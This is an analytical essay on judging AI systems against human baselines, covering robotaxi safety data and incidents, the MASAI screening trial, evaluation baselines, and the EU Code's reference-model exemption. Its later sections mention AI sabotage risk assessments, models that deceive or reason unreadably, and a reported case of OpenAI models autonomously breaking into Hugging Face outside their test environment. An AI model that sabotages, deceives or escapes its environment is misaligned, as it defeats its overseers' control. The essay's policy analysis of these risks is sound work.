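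These results cover only Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a more relevant human baseline, ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and fewer from Cruise. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every American company that reports crashes. Because most of them don't publish mileage, it compares the mix of crash types and can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's on which types have become less common.

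The figures also compare Waymo's cars with the average driver, while the standard in British law is a careful and competent driver. Average drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, so on that measure the cars would fall short of the British standard only if careful and competent drivers were more than about 5.6 times as safe as average. That seems unlikely, but nobody has the data to rule it out.

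### How many miles it takes

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out, in *Driving to Safety*, how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths than people do. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly that dangerous, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−rate × n). For that chance to fall to 5%:

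n = ln(20) ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars are 20% safer, showing that they are safer at all would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, because random variation can easily hide so small a difference.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first of these figures, which assumes no deaths. One death, whoever was at fault, raises it to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Larger improvements are easier to detect. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, they would have a better than four in five chance of two or fewer deaths over 580 million miles. Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter in mid-2026, so it could reach that distance around the end of 2027. The distance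 required may be higher or lower, because the death rate on city streets differs from the national one.

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show that they have fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than average drivers in the same cities. They haven't driven enough to show whether the same is true of deaths, and Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for them. The company has also driven too little in snow or on motorways to allow a comparison in those conditions.

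Waymo's crash record is also weaker evidence about the next software release than about past ones. Waymo combines results from every version because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. A regulator deciding whether to approve an update therefore has to assume that the new version is at least as good as the old ones, much as the FDA relies on the record of an earlier device.

### Testing behaviour

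Self-driving trials in Britain have covered far fewer miles than Waymo's cars. RoSPA estimates that there is one serious collision every one to two million miles. At that rate, a company would have to drive three to six million miles without a serious collision just to show that its cars are no worse than average. The small size of British trials was one reason the Department for Transport rejected a numerical target in its 2026 draft.

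The department also couldn't settle on a benchmark. *Automated vehicles* explains that risk varies between types of road, local data can be sparse, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions accurately. National trends are probably still reliable, but a comparison in one town might not be.

Companies can still use human data to support their applications. Under one of the draft principles, such data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. This specifies the human quite well, but Waymo couldn't find any mileage data for drivers of this kind, so companies will probably have to use simulated drivers or adjust the averages.

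The department wants to test how a vehicle drives instead of counting its collisions. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to turn the framework that examiners use for learners into a list of competencies for self-driving vehicles. They will use it first to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. Examiners would check, for example, whether the vehicle detects hazards early and gives cyclists enough room.

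The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving test organisation. This definition is demanding, and it is much clearer than Britain's because assessors can watch these people drive. A regulator in another country might choose a different group, and the UN's draft guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it, allows for national differences.

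The British department offers no data for its assumption that good driving behaviour leads to fewer crashes, and the evidence about human drivers is mixed. Everyone who passes a driving test has shown an examiner that they can drive competently, yet RoSPA reports that one in five new drivers crashes within a year. Some of them lack experience, and others drive differently when nobody is watching. But *Cohort II*, a 2008 study for the department by Wells and colleagues, linked Britain's hazard perception test to about 11% fewer crashes of certain kinds among new drivers. Testing the right skill may therefore reduce crashes, but not by nearly enough to guarantee safety.

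A machine won't start driving recklessly to impress friends once it has passed the test, as a person might, but its maker can tune it to the examiner's list. Once enough vehicles are on the road, regulators could check for this by comparing test scores with collision rates to see whether those that scored well have fewer collisions. RoSPA wants companies to report near misses and breaches of traffic law too, because they are common enough to reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

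### A trial with humans and AI side by side

Crash benchmarks come from records of people who happened to be driving, so researchers have to adjust for every difference they can think of between the human and AI driving. Medical researchers often prefer to test both options at the same time and assign people to them at random. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening, with more than 100,000 women enrolled from April 2021 to December 2022.

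Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, with the AI marking suspicious areas. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Screening detected more cancers in the AI-supported group, 338 compared with 262. That alone doesn't prove the screening was better, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The main test was therefore the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the screening may have missed. The researchers decided in advance that the AI-supported group would pass if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the other group's.

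Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in 2026. Women screened with AI had 1.55 such cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for those screened without it, a 12% reduction. The 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly passed. The result supports the claim that AI-supported screening isn't much worse than screening by two radiologists, but doesn't establish that it misses fewer cancers.

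A historical comparison would have been much harder to trust. If the hospitals had used AI for everyone and compared the results with those from 2018, any difference might have come from better scanners bought since then, or from women who missed appointments during the pandemic and arrived with larger tumours. Random assignment makes such changes affect both groups equally. It also makes the human baseline the radiologists working in those hospitals at that time.

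The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how well the AI would do alone. In principle, a ride-hailing company could run a similar trial of driverless taxis by randomly sending either a driverless car or a human driver to passengers who had agreed to accept either. At Waymo's latest rates, 10 million miles in each group would produce about 7 injury crashes with driverless cars and 38 with average human drivers, which is enough to tell the two groups apart. It would produce too few serious injuries to be sure of a difference in those.

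### Human baselines for AI models

Companies often compare AI models with people on tests of knowledge or skill, usually with far less care than the MASAI researchers took. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for this purpose. They concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims about whether AI or people did better, including claims that a model is "superhuman".

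Suppose a model answers 74% of a set of medical questions correctly, and five doctors average 70%, with individual scores from 55% to 85%. Five other doctors could easily have averaged 76%. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide which population they want to represent, recruit enough people from it, and report how uncertain the result is. People and models should also answer the same questions under comparable instructions. A doctor's score with two minutes per question and no reference books isn't much of a guide to how doctors perform at work.

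A badly chosen baseline can make a model look safer than it is. A model meant to replace doctors might beat tired or inexperienced ones and still make too many mistakes. When evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the baseline can instead be too good. The model might perform worse than elite security researchers, and so fall short of "human level", but still be more capable than most of the criminals who would use it.

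## When fewer crashes overall is not enough

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than average human drivers do in the same cities. They have also driven past school buses while children were getting on, and in January 2026 one of them hit a nine-year-old near a school. People who think a lower total doesn't excuse such incidents have four separate objections:

- Harm may shift from one group of people to another.
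- A machine may fail in ways that a person would not.
- One software fault can repeat in every car in a fleet.
- A driver owes other people reasonable care on each occasion, however good the driver's record.

### Harm to particular groups

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, agree that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as human drivers overall. But in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they argue that this isn't enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, road deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote a researcher who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though 900 fewer people would die. Unlike the pedestrians, the occupants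 chose to ride in the car and benefit from the trip.

Britain's draft safety principles address this objection. Under principle 6 in *Automated vehicles*, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". In the earlier notation, this adds a comparison for each group:

R(new, group) ≤ R(human drivers, group) + margin

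The draft doesn't specify how large an increase would be disproportionate. Suppose self-driving vehicles cut pedestrian deaths from 100 a year to 50, but raise cyclists' deaths from 20 to 21. Principle 6 could allow this, while a ban on any increase would keep the vehicles off the road, and 49 more people would die each year. If cyclists' deaths doubled to 40, the total would still fall by 30, but the increase would surely be disproportionate. The Department for Transport's explanation of the principle says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which sounds stricter than the principle. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission report on ethics also took the strict view.

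The Waymo figures the department quotes show no sign of such a shift between broad groups. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. But children at school buses are a tiny share of pedestrians, so their risk could be much higher without noticeably changing these totals.

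### Mistakes a person would not make

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact sent her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what happened next from reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off. Its software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to pull out of traffic after a side impact. The taxi dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a tyre on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

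Crash statistics would record this as one injury crash started by another driver. Comparison with a person shows what the robotaxi did wrong, because Cruise's own consultants conceded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Cruise blamed the human driver who hit the pedestrian first, but Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, points out that this driver had no part in the dragging.

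Comparison was also misleading because the consultants kept changing the baseline, and a company that can do this for each second of a crash can make almost any crash look reasonable. While the woman was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. The consultants explained that the software had confidently predicted she would be clear in time, which is a standard for a very capable machine. When she came back into the lane, the taxi could have narrowly avoided her by braking immediately, but the consultants then compared it with a human driver, who could not have reacted that fast.

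Cruise's chief executive similarly cited the fleet's overall safety record to justify keeping it running after the crash, which he called an extremely rare "edge case".

Regulators didn't accept that reasoning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In its order, which appears in a filing published by the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2023), the department declared the vehicles unsafe for the public and cited the attempt to pull over. It also noted that Cruise hadn't disclosed the second movement, and Koopman thinks this was probably the main reason for the suspension. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025).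 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting (Fortune, 2024) and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for a report that left out the dragging.

People who judge safety by the average could reply that humans also make mistakes that machines don't, and that a human driver hit this woman and fled. A strange cause doesn't make an injury worse, but it suggests that the developers overlooked a whole kind of situation, and there may be others. Millions of ordinary miles are weak evidence about such rare situations, so a failure like this one should reduce confidence in the safety record more than a single crash normally would.

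### One fault in every car

A careless driver endangers the people near one car, but a fault in new software can reach thousands of cars within weeks, as happened when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars also had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. The recall report Waymo submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 3,067 affected vehicles. As on the Boeing 737 MAX, a change to one part of the system made an older part dangerous.

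The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of no collisions. But Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November reassuring it about the updates. Some of the cars in those five violations may not yet have had the new software.

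Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, estimates that the cars were "perhaps 10x worse". To settle this, researchers would need to know how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus and how often they pass one. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall the software.

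A later incident shows that driving as well as humans do may not be enough. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals, and the worker wrongly answered "No", so the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo did no worse than those drivers, and arguably better, but Texas law requires every driver to stop regardless of what others do.

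In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the fix complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Another problem of this kind led Waymo to recall 3,791 driving systems in May 2026, because the software might drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026).

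Shared faults also make a good record less reassuring. Suppose 3,000 human drivers have three injury crashes a month between them. A fleet of 3,000 self-driving cars has one in a normal month, but in one month out of 100 a bad update causes 300. The fleet's long-run average is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 300 ≈ 4 crashes a month

This fleet is more dangerous than the human drivers. But it has a 70% chance of going three years without a bad month (0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70), and its record would then look three times as good as theirs. Koopman and Widen make the same point about predictions that treat crashes as independent.

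Shared software also has an advantage, because Waymo could update its whole fleet in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain every careless driver. A company can reduce the danger of a faulty update by sending it to a few cars first, although a small trial might miss a fault that appears only near school buses.

### Reasonable care on each occasion

If a driver with a perfect 40-year record runs a red light and kills someone, a court asks what the driver did at that junction. The record might reduce the sentence, but it doesn't affect guilt. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They think a company whose cars halve road deaths should still be held responsible if one of those cars runs a red light and kills someone.

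Koopman and Widen developed this idea in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) and *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), where they propose a new legal category, the "computer driver". After a crash, a court would ask whether a person who drove the same way in the same conditions would have been negligent. If so, the manufacturer would be responsible. An injured person could still sue over a defective product, but proving a defect in complex software is difficult and expensive. Koopman and Widen consider negligence a cheaper and more efficient way to deal with everyday crashes.

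Their standard still compares the system with a human, but on one piece of driving at a time. In an online discussion, Koopman said this kind of comparison is valid but comparing overall statistics is not. He acknowledged that judging each incident separately may not prevent the most harm, but he expects the public to demand it. Given Waymo's record on injury crashes, he is too dismissive of the statistics, though he is right that Waymo's record doesn't apply to other companies.

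Koopman and Widen don't want regulators to rely on blame alone either. If self-driving cars brake unexpectedly, human drivers may rear-end them twice as often as they rear-end other cars, and the law would usually blame the human drivers. So Koopman and Widen want a fleet to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer crashes in total.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how the choice of human driver can change the result of the comparison. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind an SUV near an elementary school, and an empty Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

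Koopman objects that this comparison starts when the child appears. Children were arriving at school, cars were double-parked and a crossing guard was nearby, so a careful driver would already have slowed down. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed matters. The distance a car needs to brake depends on the square of its speed. In slowing from 17 to 6 mph, the Waymo covered enough distance to stop completely from about 16 mph:

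√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16

The same calculation gives about 10 mph for the modelled human, assuming the child appears at the same distance and the driver brakes equally hard.

| Driver | Speed when the child appeared | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, in Waymo's model | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo's car, if it had been going slower | 15 mph | No impact |
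| Attentive human who had already slowed down | 10 mph | No impact |

The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended only about 40 feet away, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's figures are a misleading defence of its car's driving because they leave out the decision to approach at 17 mph. The figures may well be right, though, and the car probably did react better than a person would have.

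NHTSA is investigating that decision and asks in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. That question is much closer to Koopman and Widen's test than to Waymo's. Neither agency had reached a conclusion when the safety board published its preliminary account in March 2026.

### Whether a stricter test costs lives

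The main reply to all four objections is Kalra and Groves's argument that more people will die if we wait for safer cars. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of automated driving, calls this the hardest to dismiss of the arguments against holding the cars to the standard of a professional driver. It answers that the argument would justify any system that beats the average, however badly it behaved around children. Someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could accept that consequence, so that answer doesn't refute the argument.

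Regulators seldom have to choose between allowing a fleet and banning it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it would. A pause like this loses a few hours of safer driving a day until the company fixes the fault.

Holding a company liable for deaths does not take its cars off the road. Suppose self-driving cars kill 50 people in a year in which human drivers would have killed 100, and ten of the 50 deaths result from driving that would be negligent in a person. Banning the cars would lead to 50 more deaths. Making the company pay for the ten deaths lets it keep operating and gives it a reason to prevent similar ones.

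The cost could still become so high that companies withdraw from difficult streets. Changing Lanes warns of this risk, and of courts deciding what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong. It recommends setting clear rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during school hours. For other places, it recommends that companies disclose what their cars detected and how the cars responded, and that regulators promise not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault.

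The reply also assumes that the computer driver is what makes the cars safer. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. The same cars would be even safer with people driving them. If people could buy those cars and drive them, refusing the computer driver would cause no additional deaths.

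### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen report that, according to an influential survey Liu and colleagues published in 2019, the cars might be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would have to be about a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable. If self-driving cars had done all the driving in the US in 2016, meeting the first standard would have meant roughly 7,400 to 9,250 deaths instead of 37,000, and meeting the second would have meant about 370. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as average drivers on injury crashes, so by that measure they would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

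Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan linked such demands in 2021 to two biases. People tend to distrust algorithms, and most think they drive better than average. Suppose a woman believes she has half the average driver's risk. A car that is 30% safer than average has 0.7 times the average risk, so she would expect it to be 40% more dangerous than driving herself. If she overestimates her driving, her demand is partly a mistake. But some people really are that safe, and switching to a car that only beats the average would increase their risk.

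More recent British research is less clear about how much safety matters to people. The DG Cities survey suggested that a stricter standard could win more support, but *Automated vehicles* reports that many people in the survey didn't treat safety as a priority. Describing the vehicles' safety features persuaded people more than pointing out human error. In the department's workshops, one person suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. That standard would be demanding, but far less so than a hundredfold reduction in deaths.

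These answers are a poor basis for a numerical limit. People answering a survey can ask for a car to be a hundred times safer without having to accept the deaths that might occur while companies try to build it. Most people don't have a clear idea of their present risk on the road, so they may not know what a fivefold reduction would mean. They may also behave differently once driverless taxis are cheap and familiar. But ridership isn't enough to set the limit either, because it reflects only the choices of passengers, and pedestrians have no choice about having the cars on their street.

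## Exempting a new AI model because it resembles an assessed one

Anthropic spent six months assessing whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the work people gave it, and needed information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. AI companies release new models every few months, so they would like one model's assessment to cover the next. As with the knee implant, if little has changed, a second assessment would mostly repeat the first.

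Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's Code of Practice excuses a company from some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only this chapter.

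The exemption applies separately to each "systemic risk", a large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. Every company has to consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and mass manipulation. A new model can therefore qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks but not on manipulation.

### The reference model

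In the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a reference model has to meet three conditions. First, it must either have been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules), or have been on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025.

The second condition is that the company knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for someone else's model if the company has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including its parameters (the numbers that training produces). The assumption doesn't apply just because a company can download a rival's model, since the download may include little information about the model's training or safeguards.

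Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

The allowance for older models is generous. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the European market. Any of them could serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process, provided it met the other two conditions. But the allowance matters less over time, because an old model can serve as a reference only for new models that are no more capable than it is.

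### Similar enough to qualify

A new model must also meet three conditions. The company must first look for ways the model could cause the harm in question, and foresee no scenario materially different from those for the reference model.

Next, the company runs light-weight benchmarks, or quick standard tests, of the model's general capabilities and of the capabilities relevant to the risk. On every one of them:

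score(new) ≤ score(reference)

A high score counts against the model here, because a model that is better at finding flaws in software is also more useful to an attacker. The Code allows a "negligible margin of error" and lets the company disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk.

The last condition covers what benchmarks miss. The company must not know of any difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and must have no other reason to think that the risk has risen.

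Two models can get the same score on a test and still differ in ability. If each answers 200 questions about cyberattacks and gets 40% right, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference between them extends almost 10 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing the interval to 1 point in either direction would take about 18,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones.

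The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information. Unlike the margin in the earlier formulas, this one makes the test harder to pass. If a benchmark is only accurate to within 3 points, a cautious company would want its new model to score at least 3 points below the reference. The Code gives no figure and doesn't explain how a wide safety margin fits with permission to disregard minor increases, so two companies could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

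### Which duties fall away

A company whose model qualifies no longer has to:

- have independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk before release
- give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among its most capable and qualifies for every risk the company has identified
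- publish a summary of its report on the model

It can also skip publishing a summary of its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk, but only if all its models qualify.

The company still has to do most of the work, including identifying the risks, testing the model itself, deciding whether each risk is acceptable, protecting the model from theft, monitoring its use and reporting serious incidents. In its report to the AI Office, the company must justify its choice of reference model and explain how the new model meets each condition.

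The exemption mainly spares the company scrutiny by outsiders. That is an odd check to remove, because the company itself decides whether its model qualifies, and outside evaluators are the most likely to notice a mistake. Under the *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025, an unofficial copy), a company that goes without outside evaluators because it found nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't expressly require this of a company that relies on similarity, although its general safety margin may have much the same effect.

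### Three models in a row

Suppose a company called Alder releases three models, each from its own training run. The separate runs matter because a Commission guideline treats everything a company later develops from one large initial training run as the same model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this guideline. Under it, Alder would revise its existing assessment for an ordinary update and could reuse the parts that still held.

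Alder's tests are precise enough that it can treat a difference of up to 1 point as negligible.

| Benchmark score | Alder 1 | Alder 2 | Alder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 70.0 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Cyberattack skills | 40.0 | 40.8 | 41.6 |

Alder 1 goes through the full assessment, outside evaluators test it, and the company finds its risks acceptable. Alder 2 is cheaper to run and has the same tools and safeguards. Its cyberattack score is 0.8 points above Alder 1's, a difference small enough to count as negligible, so the company releases it without outside evaluation of its cyberattack risk.

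Alder 3 scores 1.6 points above Alder 1, so it fails that comparison unless the company can show that the increase is minor and doesn't materially raise the risk. But it scores only 0.8 points above Alder 2, so it would pass easily if Alder 2 could be its reference.

The Code does not expressly state whether an exempted model can become a reference. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a different part of the Code, but its method of interpretation is useful here. The method is to consider the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text, then the purpose.

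The requirement that a reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" is open to interpretation. Alder could argue that Alder 2 completed every step that applied to it, because outside evaluation was never required for that model.

The surrounding text supports the opposite answer. If a model loses its exemption, Appendix 2 requires the company to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, so an exempted model has presumably not completed that process. The Code is also supposed to make companies assess systemic risks, and a chain of exempted models would let them avoid part of that assessment.

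So Alder 2 probably can't be a reference, and the company has to compare Alder 3 with Alder 1. This prevents the kind of drift that is possible with medical devices. However many exempted models follow, none can score more than 1 point above a fully assessed one, apart from minor increases that don't materially affect risk. On the other reading, each model could add another 0.8 points, and the eleventh would have a cyberattack score of 48.

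The company can still raise the baseline by putting Alder 3 through the full assessment. That isn't drift in the earlier sense, because the company would have to show that the higher risk was acceptable in itself. But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the strength of this protection depends on how good those criteria are.

A reference model can also lose its status. Suppose researchers discover that Alder 1 is much better at attacking power stations than its tests suggested. The company then has six months to find another reference for Alder 2 or complete everything it skipped, including the outside evaluation. A separate rule requires the company to restrict or withdraw a model if necessary when the risk is no longer acceptable, so it can't keep selling a model it knows to be dangerous. But if nobody yet knows whether Alder 2 has the same ability, Alder 2 could stay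 on the market for six months before an outsider checks.

### Comparison with 510(k)

| | EU exemption for AI models | American 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, which sends its reasons to the AI Office | FDA reviewers, before the device goes on sale |
| Older products accepted as baselines | Models on the market before 10 July 2025 | Devices on the market before 28 May 1976, unless they need premarket approval |
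| New kinds of danger | No materially different risk scenario | No different questions of safety or effectiveness |
| Performance | Capability scores no higher than the baseline's | At least as safe and effective as the baseline |
| Baselines that themselves passed by comparison | Probably not allowed | Allowed |
| If the baseline turns out to be unsafe | Six months to find another or finish the full assessment | Existing clearances stand unless the FDA acts |
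| What the company avoids | Mostly scrutiny by outsiders | Having to prove safety and effectiveness independently |

The EU rule is stricter where the 510(k) process failed with surgical mesh. When Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, Ethicon did not have to find a new predicate for its own sling. Under a rule like the EU's, if the recall showed that ProteGen's risk was unacceptable, Ethicon would have had six months to find a new predicate or run the missing tests. The EU rule also requires an AI company to explain any difference that might matter, while a 510(k) applicant can use a predicate with quite different technology.

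The EU rule is weaker than the FDA's because it lets the company judge its own comparison. FDA reviewers can refuse a comparison before anyone uses the device. The AI Office generally receives the company's reasoning on the day the model goes on sale, and sometimes up to 15 business days later. If the company has chosen a poor reference model, millions of people may be using the new one by the time an official reads that reasoning.

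Nobody had to examine the first reference models before they qualified, which is the same weakness the first predicates had. But the EU's choice should matter for only a few years, as long as companies can't build chains of comparisons from those models as they did from the devices of 1976.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

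By early December, no company appears to have announced using the exemption, and the AI Office appears to have published no decision on it. That is weak evidence that nobody has used it, because a company explains its use of the exemption in a report to the AI Office, and the exemption removes the duty to publish a summary of that report. The public might learn only that no outsider had evaluated the model.

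The exemption also doesn't help with the models that attract the most attention. A company's most capable model yet will score higher than all its earlier ones, so it can't qualify unless the company has detailed knowledge of a more capable model made by someone else. Smaller, cheaper models are more likely to qualify.

The AI Office also needs to find out when a reference model is no longer safe. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Under the Code, a serious incident can justify reassessing similar models as well as the one involved, but officials can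 insist on this only if they know about the incident.

### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

Anthropic had its own version of the exemption before the Code existed. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in October 2024, the company first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two things was enough:

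- Automated tests in risky fields showed progress equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation a company would need to reach the same performance with unchanged algorithms.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Otherwise the policy required no further testing, although the executive in charge of it could order a full assessment. Anthropic has since replaced the rule.

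The rule dealt well with gradual increases in compute because it compared each new model with the last one assessed. Suppose Anthropic fully assessed one model and then made a second with three times its effective compute. The second would be exempt. A third, with three times the effective compute of the second, would need a full assessment because it would have nine times that of the first.

A threefold increase is still a lot to leave unexamined, and a model that much stronger would probably fail the Code's benchmark condition. The rule was also based mainly on a model's capabilities and gave little weight to how it tended to behave. A new model that was equally capable but more likely to deceive people would not have counted as notably more capable.

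### A risk report that covers later models

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 took behaviour into account. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 taking harmful actions of its own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They then set out when the same conclusion would hold for later models. Anthropic (2025) lists circumstances that would put it in doubt unless further investigation resolved the problem, including these:

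- The company deploys a newly fine-tuned model widely without auditing its alignment, or how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Very small changes are exempt.
- The new model's reasoning is better than Opus 4's by at least three months' progress at the pace of early 2025.
- The model does much more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.
- Training involves at least a fivefold scale-up from the previous model that the report covers.
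- The model works in a setting where it could do serious harm and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing.
- A major government comes to rely so heavily on an AI model that it could influence high-stakes decisions.

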